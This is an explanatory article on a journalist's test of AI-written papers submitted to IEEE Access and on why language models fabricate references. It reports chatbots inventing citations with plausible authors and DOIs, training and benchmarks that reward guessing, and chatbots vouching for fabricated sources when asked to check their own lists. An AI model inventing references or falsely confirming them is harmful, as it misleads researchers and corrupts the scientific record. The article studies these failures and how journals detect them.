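# Two AI-generated papers submitted to IEEE Access and rejected over their references

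## What was submitted to IEEE Access and what the journal decided

In 2026 the science writer Benjamin Skuse had artificial intelligence (AI) produce two research papers and submitted them to the engineering journal IEEE Access to see what would happen. Both were about optical solitons, which are pulses or beams of light that hold their shape as they travel. The journal had agreed to the plan beforehand. It rejected both papers before peer review, in which independent experts assess a paper before a journal decides on it, mainly because of their reference lists. One paper cited works that do not exist, while the other cited real works but relied heavily on preprints, which are papers made public before peer review, for example on the server arXiv.

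Skuse is a freelance writer, not a working physicist. His Live Science contributor profile lists a doctorate in applied mathematics from the University of Edinburgh, a master's degree in science communication, and work for publications including New Scientist, Physics World and IEEE Spectrum. He described the test in an IEEE Spectrum article titled "I Used AI to Generate a Scientific Paper".

That article was online by 28 October 2026. The fullest retelling, by the Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), came out the next morning under the title *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題*. Shorter versions circulated in mid-November, so the story can seem a few weeks more recent than it is. The exact date the two manuscripts went to the journal is less clear, because 林 gives a date for the article but not for the test.

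### How a paper gets into IEEE Access

The IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) is the world's largest professional organisation for engineering and applied science, according to its own magazine, IEEE Spectrum. It runs conferences, publishes journals and maintains technical standards, including Wi-Fi. IEEE Access, now in its second decade, is the journal that takes papers from every field the organisation covers. Its *About* page describes it as online-only, free to read and funded by author fees. The fee was $2,160 per article in October 2026, according to Manusights' *IEEE Access review time*, a commercial guide for people submitting papers.

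IEEE Access aims to publish papers within four to six weeks of submission, and its editors either accept or reject a paper, with no round of revisions. The journal's page lists an acceptance rate of 27%, but that may be out of date, because Manusights found a figure of 20% on the journal's site in October.

According to IEEE Access' *Stages of Peer Review*, staff first check a submission's grammar, formatting and use of the correct template. The journal then runs an integrity check, using software to compare the text with published work for plagiarism and confirming that no author is on the IEEE's list of prohibited participants and that the paper is not under consideration elsewhere. Next, an experienced editor decides whether the topic fits the journal and whether the technical substance is good enough. A paper that fails at this stage gets a "desk rejection", which means it is returned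 without detailed comments from reviewers.

All of this is pre-review screening, the checks by software and editorial staff that a submission must pass before it goes to reviewers. If it passes, an associate editor takes charge of the paper, vets it again and invites researchers who know the subject to review it. At least two of them must submit reviews. The associate editor makes a decision after receiving their recommendations, and an accepted paper goes to the production staff. A diagram in IEEE Access' *Reviewer Information* (2025) shows the same sequence, starting with the administrators' checks.

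The journal's page lists all of these steps, including the formatting check, under "peer review". The term ordinarily means only the reading of a paper by outside experts, and the difference matters a good deal for Skuse's test.

That public description mentions references only once, as part of the reviewers' role, which is to judge whether the works cited are applicable and sufficient. In practice, the journal has tools that examine references much earlier. *IEEE Publishing Ethics Team Upholds Research Integrity* describes a 2024 pilot that added software from the STM Integrity Hub, a shared service for scholarly publishers, to the IEEE Access workflow. IEEE has also announced a partnership with the company Clear Skies to screen submissions on a large scale.

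Reviewers know about this filter. In its *Reviewer Best Practices*, IEEE Access responds to the question of whether reviewers may run a manuscript through plagiarism software by telling them that every submission has already been extensively screened for plagiarism and author misconduct. This is a sensible division of labour, but it gives reviewers some reason to think that a bad paper the screening missed has already been checked.

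### Two papers, two refusals

The opening of Head Topics' Japanese-language summary, *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革*, merges two manuscripts into one. It describes an experiment in submitting an AI-written paper that ended in rejection over fabricated citations and references to preprints. The rest of the summary makes clear that no single paper had both faults. The singular "Paper" in Skuse's title may have added to the confusion.

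Skuse had the free chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini write one manuscript piece by piece, using more than 20 prompts. Both chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained to predict text. The manuscript described research that nobody had carried out. IEEE Access rejected it over fabricated citations, which are references to works that do not exist, whether a person or a model invented them. Mahoney, the executive editor, put the manuscript through two checking tools. One flagged a batch of references as fabricated, and the other listed a larger batch that it could not verify. The second finding is weaker, because a reference that a tool cannot match to a record may still be genuine. According to 林, these results made the editors doubt the paper. Nothing in that account suggests that the software detected the larger deception, that the study had never taken place.

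The other manuscript came from the company Analemma's FARS (Fully Automated Research System), which plans, runs and writes up computational studies. Skuse gave it much the same subject, the use of LLMs to model how solitons behave. This paper was therefore based on an actual study, although 林 notes that nobody has independently verified its results. Mahoney reported no fabricated citations in it, but she objected that it relied on a large number of preprints. Head Topics reports that they made up most of the reference list. A paper that relies mainly on preprints relies on work that no journal's reviewers have yet examined, although citing preprints is acceptable and many are sound. Mahoney also noticed meaningless labels and other oddities in the figures, which the integrity software had not flagged.

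The FARS paper may not have been formally rejected. According to 林, Mahoney said that the journal's team *would* reject a manuscript like this because of its preprints, which sounds like an editor's verdict within an agreed test. Head Topics reports a plain rejection, which sounds like a formal decision of the kind any author might receive. In either case, IEEE Access published neither paper and sent neither to reviewers.

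### What kind of test it was

Skuse got consent from both Mahoney and the IEEE before submitting anything, unlike in a hoax, where the editors find out afterwards. This meant that no reviewer spent unpaid time on a made-up experiment and there was no danger of a false paper being published. Skuse could also learn what the tools had found and what the editor thought of it, whereas an ordinary author might have received only a short letter.

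The drawback was that Mahoney, the editor, knew who had sent the papers. This makes no difference to software that checks references against a database, but it could considerably affect a person's judgment. Skuse had deleted the notice in the FARS manuscript that disclosed the use of an automated research system and had put his own name on the paper, so the text no longer disclosed its origin. However, Mahoney knew he was a journalist and had approved his plan to submit AI-written papers. She might also have spotted the odd labels in a stranger's manuscript while working through many others, as experienced editors do catch such things, but the test cannot show whether she would have. Her observations about the figures therefore deserve more caution than the software's findings about the references.

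The IEEE owns both the magazine that ran the story and the journal that was tested, so it has an obvious interest in its screening looking good. There is no sign that this affected the result, and the published account includes the tools' failure to catch the faulty figures. An independent test would still carry more weight.

A bigger weakness is the small sample. Skuse submitted only two manuscripts, on one subject, to one journal, and had nothing to compare them with. At IEEE Access's acceptance rate of 27%, two papers drawn at random from its ordinary submissions would both be rejected with a probability of 0.73 × 0.73, or about 53%. At the 20% rate that Manusights found, the probability rises to 64%. The comparison is rough, since those rates cover rejections at every stage and Skuse's papers were rejected at an early one. The two rejections alone are therefore very weak evidence about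 how well the journal copes with AI-written work. The reasons for them are more useful, because they identify specific faults that the checks found.

A proper comparison would have needed at least two more sets of papers. Running the same tools on a few dozen genuine soliton papers would have shown how often they wrongly flag a legitimate reference. Submitting a few dozen AI-written papers, by different people using different systems, would have given a rough estimate of how many get past the journal's checks. With only two manuscripts, both rates remain unknown.

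The test did not assess peer reviewers, who never saw either manuscript. Head Topics concludes that an amateur without expertise in AI can produce a superficially plausible paper, but that fooling publishers' automated defences and reviewers is still difficult. The claim about automated defences has some support, chiefly from the chatbot paper, although they identified no fabricated citations in the FARS paper and did not flag its peculiar figures. The claim about reviewers has no support. "Amateur" also understates the expertise of a man who has a doctorate in applied mathematics and, according to 林, chose solitons because he knew the subject.

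The closest thing to a review of the chatbot paper came from Gaetano Assanto, who studies optical solitons at Roma Tre University in Rome. He looked at it at the request of Skuse, a journalist he had worked with before. Assanto found the format professional but the abstract overloaded with abbreviations, and he questioned some of the paper's claims about the physics. This is a small point in favour of experts, but he was only one reader and did not have to recommend acceptance or rejection. A reviewer for IEEE Access, by contrast, has a deadline, does not know the author and has every reason to presume that the experiment took place.

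Another reason not to treat the screening result as evidence about reviewers is that they only see papers that pass screening. If software removes manuscripts with invented references, the AI-written papers that reach reviewers will tend to have clean reference lists, and those are presumably harder to recognise. It would therefore be more interesting to know how reviewers would handle the chatbot paper with its references repaired than how they would have handled the original.

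### The integrity manager's warning

According to Head Topics, the IEEE's research integrity manager has warned that the problem goes well beyond a technical failure at one journal, because papers like these could erode the scientific record as a whole and the trust in the scientific process built up over many years. Head Topics does not name the manager and paraphrases the warning in Japanese, so its general meaning is more certain than its exact wording.

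The scientific record is the body of published research that later research relies on. Researchers often trust a reference without checking it. If the cited work does not exist, the reference gives the claim no support, and a later paper that repeats both makes them look better established. A false paper with impeccable references could do the same kind of damage and would be harder to find afterwards.

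Skuse's test supports one part of this warning by showing that a capable person with free tools and some patience can produce something that looks like a research paper without doing any research. It does not show harm to the published record, because neither paper was published. The warning is about manuscripts submitted without telling the editor in advance, and how many of them there are. Judging it requires counts of fabricated references in published papers.

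## How chatbots wrote the first paper and why they invented references

Skuse writes in IEEE Spectrum that he had the chatbots write the first paper piece by piece, without editing their output directly or getting expert help. 林 lists the abstract, methods, figures and references among the pieces. The chatbots refused some of Skuse's requests, but he still ended up with a complete manuscript.

Chatbots are well suited to writing a research paper one section at a time, because each section has a conventional form. In ordinary research, the sections also constrain each other, since the methods describe what somebody did and the results limit what the abstract can claim. In this paper, each section only had to read like a typical example of its kind. The problem is easiest to catch in the reference list, because a stranger can look up a reference in a minute but can't do the same for an experiment.

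Assanto found two faults: an overloaded abstract, which reflected how the prose was produced, and doubtful physics, which took knowledge of the field to spot. 林 does not record him saying anything about the references. That is understandable, because a specialist reading a paper as a favour will mostly read the physics and has no reason to stop at a familiar-looking name in a familiar journal.

Gemini did better on that point, identifying seven references as fabricated when it checked them. The publishers' tools later flagged 12 as fabricated and could not verify 24. It seems odd at first that chatbots wrote references that a chatbot could identify as false.

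### How a model assembles a reference

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program picks one and adds it to the text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that these probabilities fit an enormous body of existing writing. The model does not look anything up unless the developer has connected a search tool.

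That body of writing contains a vast number of references, and they all follow a few rigid patterns, so a model learns the form of a reference very well. It learns much less about most individual papers, because a famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists and in discussions of all kinds, while an ordinary one appears in a handful. A model can therefore learn what a reference about solitons looks like without learning much about most of the papers on solitons.

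Suppose the model has to supply a source for a sentence about light beams in a particular material. It starts with a surname that often appears near such sentences, then adds co-authors who are likely given that surname. It builds the title from the topic's vocabulary, picks a likely journal such as *Optics Letters*, and adds a volume number that roughly fits the year. It finishes with the DOI (digital object identifier), a string that leads to a paper's page online. The first part of a DOI depends on the publisher and is easy to predict, but the rest is often close to arbitrary. If the model has learned a particular paper well, the likely pieces are also the true ones. Otherwise, the same process produces likely pieces that belong to no single paper, and nothing in it marks which pieces are recalled and which are invented.

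A whole reference is also more likely to contain an error than any one of its fields. If a model had an 80% chance of getting each of five fields right, independently of the others, it would get the whole reference right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 7,581 answers in which a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it. The journal was right in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the list of authors was right in only 51.7% of those where it could be assessed. When the list was wrong, the model had typically named the first author correctly and made up the rest. Other answers paired a real title with another paper's identifier. One gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease, but its number in PubMed, the main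 index of medical papers, belonged to a paper on orthodontics. Longreads quotes Kathryn Weber-Boer of the research-data company Digital Science, who has also seen invented DOIs attached to genuine references.

Language models invent people in the same way. According to 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, researchers at Samsung and the University of Warsaw found an "Elena Vasquez" and a "Marcus Chen" in hundreds of unrelated AI-generated documents, as volcano experts, astronauts and academic co-authors. Neither person exists, but models tend to produce these names when the text calls for an expert.

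If weak memory is the cause, models should invent fewer references when the literature is famous and more when it is obscure or new, and two studies suggest that they do. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, had 13 models list papers from 40 areas of computer science and found that 27.61% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Most work from 2025 had appeared too late to be in the training text. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found that the real papers models named were unusually prominent, with a median of between 359 and 1,132 citations depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the typical paper in those fields.

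Skuse's topic made invented references more likely. A paper on using LLMs to model solitons needs some sources that are both specialised and recent, and models are worst at citing those accurately.

Naser also ran a control that is relevant to how Skuse worked. He put the same topics to ten models without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. The models produced references, real or invented, when a prompt called for them. A human author usually reads a paper before citing it, but a model prompted for a reference section has to supply references for text that is already written.

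### Why training leaves the guesses in

A chatbot could also reply that it does not know a suitable paper. The best-known explanation of why chatbots so often guess instead is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, at Georgia Tech. A "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood produced by a model. One part of their argument covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and the other covers the later stages of training that turn it into an assistant.

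The part about pretraining connects writing with judging. Take all the plausible references that anyone could write down. V of them are valid, and E of them are errors, meaning that they refer to nothing. Now imagine a test in which half the items are valid references, drawn as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge: count an item as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

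error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

The ratio V/E is tiny here because there are far more plausible references to nonexistent papers than there are real papers. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the items it accepts and those items' share of real text.

To prove this, suppose the judge wrongly accepts a fraction m of the errors. There are m × E of these, each with a probability above 1/E, so the model writes one of them at least a fraction m of the time. Suppose the judge also rejects valid references that make up a fraction v of real text. A well-calibrated model gives the rejected items a total probability of about v, as in real text. At most V/E of that can fall on valid items, since there are no more than V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest falls on errors. The two amounts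 add up to m + v, less the small corrections. The sum m + v is twice the judge's error rate, because valid references and errors each make up half the test. So if the judge errs on 15% of the items, the model writes errors at least about 30% of the time.

The inequality implies that a model that judges badly will also write badly, but not the reverse. Gemini could therefore help write the list and still judge it well enough to pick out seven invented references.

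Some facts are hard to judge because they follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a person's birthday from their name, so a model has either seen it or not. Kalai and colleagues show that, for such facts, a calibrated model's error rate is at least about as high as the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays there occur once, we should expect the model to answer at least 20% of birthday questions wrongly. The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. A naturalist who has caught many species exactly once should expect that many more remain uncaught. Similarly, the number of facts that occur once in the training text indicates how many the model has never seen.

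The argument about birthdays also applies to the identifier at the end of a reference, but less clearly to the reference as a whole. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala, two of the same researchers, pointed out that publications tend to appear more than once in training text, so their counting argument gives no statistical reason for a model to invent them. On that view, invented references are a failure of memory that better models could overcome. The inequality about judging still applies, because it holds whatever makes the judging hard, including a model too limited to retain what it has seen several times. The bound from facts seen once probably applies to obscure papers, but hardly at all to famous ones.

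The second part of the argument is that scoring rewards guessing. Developers compare models on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. A model that always guesses will outrank an equally knowledgeable model that abstains when it lacks the answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that grade this way, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

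The proposed remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t in the question and to deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a chance p of being right is then worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.5 a mistake costs one point, and the 10% guess is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. With a threshold of 0.75 a mistake costs three points. A model that is 80% sure should still answer, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 0.9 the cost is nine points, the same answer is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and the model does better to abstain.

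The argument that scoring rewards guessing applies less neatly to references than to quiz questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) observes that guessing is always better than declining to answer only in multiple-choice tests, where even a blind guess is sometimes right. On an open question, guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some relevant knowledge. A reference invented from nothing has practically no chance of matching a real paper, so an ordinary benchmark would give it zero points, the same as an honest refusal. Such scoring neither encourages nor discourages inventing a reference from nothing, but it does encourage guessing when the model half-remembers a paper.

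The bound on pretraining assumes that the calibration error δ is small. Pretraining tends to produce good calibration, but later stages of training can destroy it, so the bound is not guaranteed to apply to a finished chatbot. The bound also does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a fixed list of facts and said "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be a poor predictor of text.

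Simple arithmetic shows that guessing wins under certain scoring rules, but the claim that these rules cause actual chatbots to invent references is about how companies train their products, and it needs separate evidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly objects that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a reward for guessing as causes but do not separate the two by experiment. It suggests comparing questions about obscure works that exist with questions that have no answer, because a model can recall about equally little in both cases but the honest reply is different.

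There seems to be no technical obstacle to teaching models to abstain from answering. *I-CALM* (2026) lists several training methods, including special outputs for "no answer" and rewards for using them. The measurements show that getting a model to abstain at the right times is harder.

### How often models invent references

Topaz and colleagues ran the test closest to filling in a reference list for a finished text. They removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it, including its title, authors, journal, year and identifier. The models came from eight developers, were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and could not search the web. In 50 of the passages, the missing reference was itself a published fabrication, so the researchers could see whether the same context would lead a model to fabricate another.

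They then searched four bibliographic databases for every title and checked each near match by hand. Of 24,518 answers, 55.4% named a paper that the search could not find. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model from the French company Mistral. Newer models did better, but the five from 2026 still invented 35.3% of their references and got every field right in only 31.8%. No model gave a fully correct reference in more than 54.6% of its answers. When given a passage that had been published with a fabricated reference, the models seldom repeated that reference and usually made up a new one.

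Claude Opus 4.8 has a low figure partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the answers it did give, 21.3% were fabricated, compared with only 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that hardly ever declined. If Opus 4.8 had declined mainly when it would otherwise have invented something, a smaller share of its remaining answers should have been fabricated. The comparison is loose because the coverage of passages differed between models, but it suggests that the refusals reflected a general tendency to decline more than an ability to recognize which papers the model could identify correctly.

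If a model earned one point for each real paper and lost one for each invented paper, ignoring errors in the details, Opus 4.8 would score about 28 points per 100 questions and Sonnet 4.5 at least 71. The penalty for an invented paper would have to rise to about 17 points for Opus 4.8 to score higher, and both would then score far below a model that always declined to answer.

For every developer with models of several sizes in the test, the smallest model gave the fewest real papers with a working identifier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave one in 13.1% of its answers, compared with 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. This matters to anyone whose free chatbot runs on a company's smaller model.

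In Naser's study, the share of references counted as hallucinated depended heavily on the definition. He asked ten models, mostly smaller ones, for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" works in four fields, and collected 69,557 references. Software then scored how closely each reference's title, authors and year matched records in three databases. Under a strict cut-off, between 11.4% (GPT-5 mini) and 56.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5) of a model's references counted as hallucinated. Under a looser one, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%. Most of the difference consists of real papers with a garbled title or author, and Naser classes only 6% of the failures as pure inventions that resemble no indexed work. The strict test failed 26.6% of the references in AI and language processing, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering, which has much less of its literature online.

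Naser reports failure rates of 74.1% for recent works and 55.0% for seminal ones, but the rate for all references together was about 42%. These figures are inconsistent, because an overall rate cannot be lower than the rates for both groups. The higher failure rate for recent works agrees with what Xu and colleagues found, but it is better not to rely on the two percentages.

Xu and colleagues had their 13 models produce lists of 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, and extracted 331,809 references from the output. They counted a reference as invalid if they found no title in their databases or on the web that was at least 90% similar to its title. Half were invalid, and the rate ranged from 14.23% for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to 94.93% for one from Tencent. A manual check of 400 references counted as invalid confirmed 392 of them. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 50.92%, surprisingly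 high compared with the 11.4% that Naser found for its smaller version.

Several models appear in more than one of these studies, so the studies themselves can be compared. The table shows the share of references that each study could match to a real work.

| Model | Xu and colleagues: similar title | Naser: strict match | Naser: loose match | Topaz and colleagues: title and working identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
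| DeepSeek V3.1 | 85.8% | 71.1% | 86.0% | 45.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 66.5% | 88.2% | 36.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | not tested | 50.6% | 82.0% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.5% | not tested | not tested | 34.6% |

Meta's Llama 4 Scout looks tolerable in one column and useless in another. The difference comes partly from the stricter demand for an identifier and partly from the task. A model that may choose any papers in a broad field can fall back on famous ones, while a particular sentence in a medical paper needs a specific source. A claim that a model "hallucinates 20% of its references" therefore means little without the task and the definition of a match. The harder task is probably the better guide for a manuscript like Skuse's.

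In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, however, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) tried to get ChatGPT 5 to produce a completely fabricated reference and never succeeded, although it consistently added words to titles, got authors wrong and gave invalid DOIs. They expect complete fabrications to disappear as models improve. Their attempts were informal, and they do not report how many they made or whether the chatbot could search the web. Web search may explain much of the disagreement with Xu and colleagues, because commercial chatbots often have a search tool, while researchers who use a model through a programming interface may be testing it without one. But the 2026 models tested by Topaz and colleagues still invented about a third of their references when working from memory, so better models alone have not yet solved the problem.

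### What web search changes

With a search tool, the model can copy references instead of recalling them. It writes a query, the tool returns records of existing pages or papers, and those records, with the correct title and authors, become part of the text the model reads before it writes the next token. This should prevent most outright inventions, because a model is much better at repeating text it has just read than at recalling a paper that appeared twice in its training data.

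In the one large test among these studies, however, Xu and colleagues ran their models with and without online search and found no consistent effect on the rate of invalid references. They turned on search together with a prompt to reason step by step, so their design cannot separate the two effects. A model with a search tool also may not use it for every item in a list of 30. Search may still help, but a user cannot assume that a chatbot with search has looked up each reference it gives.

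Even when a model uses the tool, it can fill gaps from memory. If the search result shows only a title and a first author, the model may add the co-authors itself. Topaz and colleagues recommend that the tool supply the complete record so that the model has nothing to fill in.

A cited paper may also fail to support the sentence it is attached to. Search engines rank results by how well they match a query, and a paper can use the same words as a claim while reporting something different, or even the opposite. The model can often read only an abstract or a snippet because the full article is behind a paywall. When a chatbot writes the text first and then looks for sources, the search will nearly always return something on the topic. Citing the closest result is then easier than deleting the unsupported claim and rewriting the text.

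The resulting reference passes every check that the cited paper exists. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* lists citations that fail to support their claims among the most common faults of AI-assisted writing, but gives no rate for them. None of the three large studies measured one either. Topaz and colleagues state that they checked whether each paper existed and whether its details were right, but not whether it supported the passage that cited it. The share of references they found fully correct is therefore an upper limit on the share that are useful.

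Search therefore changes the kind of reference errors as well as their number. Anyone with access to a database can discover that a paper was invented, but someone has to read a real paper, preferably someone who knows the subject, to discover that it was cited in the wrong place.

### What a chatbot's own check is worth

Gemini counted seven fabricated references, while the publishers' tools flagged 12. If all 12 were fabricated and the list did not change between the two checks, Gemini missed at least five. In that case, an author who removed only Gemini's seven would still have submitted a paper with invented sources.

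A model that checks references from memory relies on the same patchy knowledge it used to write the list. This may be enough for a well-known paper. For an obscure one, the model can judge little more than whether the reference looks right, and invented references look right because the model generates them to resemble real ones. The model can also wrongly reject a real paper that it has not retained.

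Xu and colleagues tested this by giving each of their 13 models 100 references, half valid and half invalid, with search switched on. The models judged 38% correctly on average, and GPT-5 judged 36% correctly. Baidu's ERNIE had the highest score, 56%, but it labelled nearly every reference invalid, including all 50 invalid ones and 44 of the 50 valid ones.

Those figures are strange because random guessing would score about 50%. A model that reliably scores lower must be responding to misleading cues. The sample may explain this, since all the references came from published papers and the bad ones had already got past authors and reviewers. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a chatbot's verdict, but a poor estimate of how often that verdict would be wrong for an ordinary manuscript.

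Asking a model the same question again is a better way to detect invented references than asking it whether a reference is real. References that one of Naser's models gave in only one of three runs matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those it gave in two or more runs. Agreement between different models was an even stronger sign. Only 16.5% of the titles that a single model named matched a real work, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more named. A model keeps returning to papers it has learned well, but an invented reference is one of many likely combinations, so it comes out differently each time.

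A strict filter would discard the references that appeared only once, though more than a quarter of them were real. Mostly famous papers would remain, and authors rarely need help finding those. Agreement between documents also doesn't prove that the details are correct. Different documents repeatedly named Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, who did not exist.

A model with a search tool can do better by looking up the reference's record. If a DOI leads to a page with the same title, authors and year, the paper exists, and the author can confirm that without relying on the chatbot. If the search finds nothing, the reference is unverified but may still be real, since it could be an old book chapter or a paper missing from the databases. Asking the chatbot to replace references that fail the check is also risky, because without a search tool it generates the replacements the same way it generated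 the originals.

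## How a journal checks whether references exist

A journal needs software to look up references, because a single submission may cite dozens of works. Bienz and colleagues built a reference checker to examine conference papers and described every step. Commercial products differ in detail but must solve the same problems.

Two entries illustrate those problems. The first is for a real 2020 conference paper by Krueger, Huang and four others, "Neurological divide: An fMRI study of prose and code writing". Suppose an author citing it types "pose" for "prose" and gives no DOI. A language model invented the second entry, which Naddaf and Quill (2026) analyzed for the journal Nature in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*. It lists a 2022 article by Schleider, Abel and Weisz, "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", on pages 351 to 378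 of volume 18 of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. No such article exists, but Schleider does study single-session treatments and has published with the co-authors, and the DOI begins like others from that journal.

### From PDF to verdict

The program first turns the PDF into plain text and finds the reference list. Bienz and colleagues' version takes everything between the last appearance of "references" or "bibliography" and the next "appendix", or the end of the file. It then splits the list at each number in square brackets. All the conferences they studied number their references that way, but a list in another style would need different rules.

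Next, the program splits each entry into authors, title, venue, year and identifier. A PDF doesn't label these parts, so the program infers them from punctuation and order. Bienz and colleagues wrote patterns for 12 layouts. If an entry fits none of them, a surname can end up in the title, and the search for that title may fail even though the reference is correct. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, measured how often this step goes wrong in their own checker, CiteTracer. It extracted the authors correctly 85.6% of the time with fixed rules alone, and 98.2% of the time when a language model reread the text. They also warn that existing parsers occasionally hallucinate fields.

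The program then looks up any DOI or arXiv number. The Schleider DOI doesn't resolve, which is suspicious, but a genuine DOI with one mistyped digit may not resolve either. If a DOI does resolve, the program still has to compare the record with the entry, because an invented reference can include another paper's DOI. The Krueger entry has no DOI, so the program goes straight to searching by title and author.

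The result of a check depends heavily on which databases it searches. *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) describes a free checker that searches Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and two large indexes of research papers, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Bienz and colleagues also used Crossref and OpenAlex, along with arXiv, dblp (a computer-science index), Google Books and a US Department of Energy database.

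A search usually returns something, so the program has to score how close the result is. It ignores capitals and punctuation and then, in one common method, counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other. The Krueger title has 60 characters and the author left out one, so the similarity is 1 − 1/60, or about 98%. Under the 90% cut-off that Xu and colleagues used, a 60-character title can have six wrong characters but a 20-character title can have only two, so a fixed percentage is harder on short titles.

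For the Schleider entry, the search will probably return other papers on single-session treatment. Their titles share some words with the invented one but fall well short of a 90% match.

Author names need a similar comparison, with allowances for initials and "et al." In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) found a published reference to the Krueger paper that omits the second and third authors. A program would flag that reference if it required the full author list, but not if it accepted any overlap.

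The program can now classify the Krueger entry as a match with a minor error and the Schleider entry as not found. A mismatch falls between the two: a record exists but disagrees with the entry on something important. Naddaf and Quill give the example of Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, who learned that a dental journal had cited him. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference named Nature as the journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. The dental journal later corrected the reference.

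CiteTracer has a separate class for entries that software cannot safely classify as real or fake, such as a blog post, an author listed as "Kate" where the record has "Katherine", or a page range that no database holds. Li and colleagues recommend that a person check these. That seems right, because a missing record and a contradictory record are different kinds of evidence, and a checker with only two labels has to treat them alike.

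The person looks in places the software could not. Naddaf and Quill describe how Nature's reporters tried the link or DOI, then searched the web, and finally opened the archives of the cited journal. That last step would settle the Schleider case, because anyone with access to volume 18 can see what is on page 351. If that page belongs to a different article, the reference is wrong, whatever the databases contain. For arXiv preprints, Bienz and colleagues also checked earlier versions, since authors sometimes change a paper's title or author list after posting it.

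### What the tools found in the chatbot paper

According to 林, the STM Integrity Hub flagged 12 references in the chatbot paper as fabricated, and a tool from Molecular Connections could not verify 24.

STM, a trade association of academic publishers, says on its *Integrity Hub* page that its operational arm, STM Solutions, developed the Hub. The Hub originally targeted paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of fabricated papers. According to figures STM (2026) published in June, the Hub contains 20 independent tools, more than 50 publishers have built it into their workflow, and it screens 200,000 papers a month. It intercepts about 1,000 of these, or 0.5%, on suspicion of paper-mill activity.

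The Hub is therefore a collection of checks, and STM lets publishers choose which outside tools to switch on, so two journals can both use it and still screen for different things. Several of its checks look at references without testing whether they exist. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024) mentions one that looks for cited works in the Retraction Watch database, which lists withdrawn papers. STM's *Integrity Hub continues to gain momentum with inclusion of PubPeer database* describes a similar check against PubPeer, a site where readers discuss published research. An invented reference should pass both, because nobody retracts or discusses a paper that does not exist. 林 does not report which part of the Hub produced the 12 flags or which databases it searched.

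Molecular Connections sells software to publishers. The tool was presumably the References Validity Check in its product Integrity Manager, which the company promotes in *Hallucinated References Are a Growing Industry Crisis. Here's How We're Solving It* (2026). In the announcement, the company says it regularly adds new data sources but doesn't name any.

The count of unmatched references should normally be larger than the count of invented ones, because a search can fail to find a genuine reference. The tools may also search different databases, misread different entries and use different cut-offs. If the Hub reports only references that are clearly invented and Integrity Manager reports every reference it cannot match, both could be working correctly and still give different counts for the same list.

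Some or all of the 12 may be among the 24, so the tools flagged between 24 and 36 separate references. Neither 林 nor Head Topics says how many references were in the list. The 24 that Molecular Connections could not verify would be 60% of a list of 40, but only 30% of a list of 80.

### How many flags a sound paper attracts

Suppose a checker fails to match 2% of genuine references. Each one then has a 0.98 chance of passing, and a sound paper with 40 references passes without a flag with probability 0.98⁴⁰, or about 0.45. The other 55% of sound papers get at least one flag. The same arithmetic gives the chance of reaching higher counts:

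| Flags | Sound 40-reference papers that reach this number |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 55% |
| 2 or more | 19% |
| 3 or more | 4.6% |
| 4 or more | 0.8% |
| 12 or more | about 1 in 70 billion |

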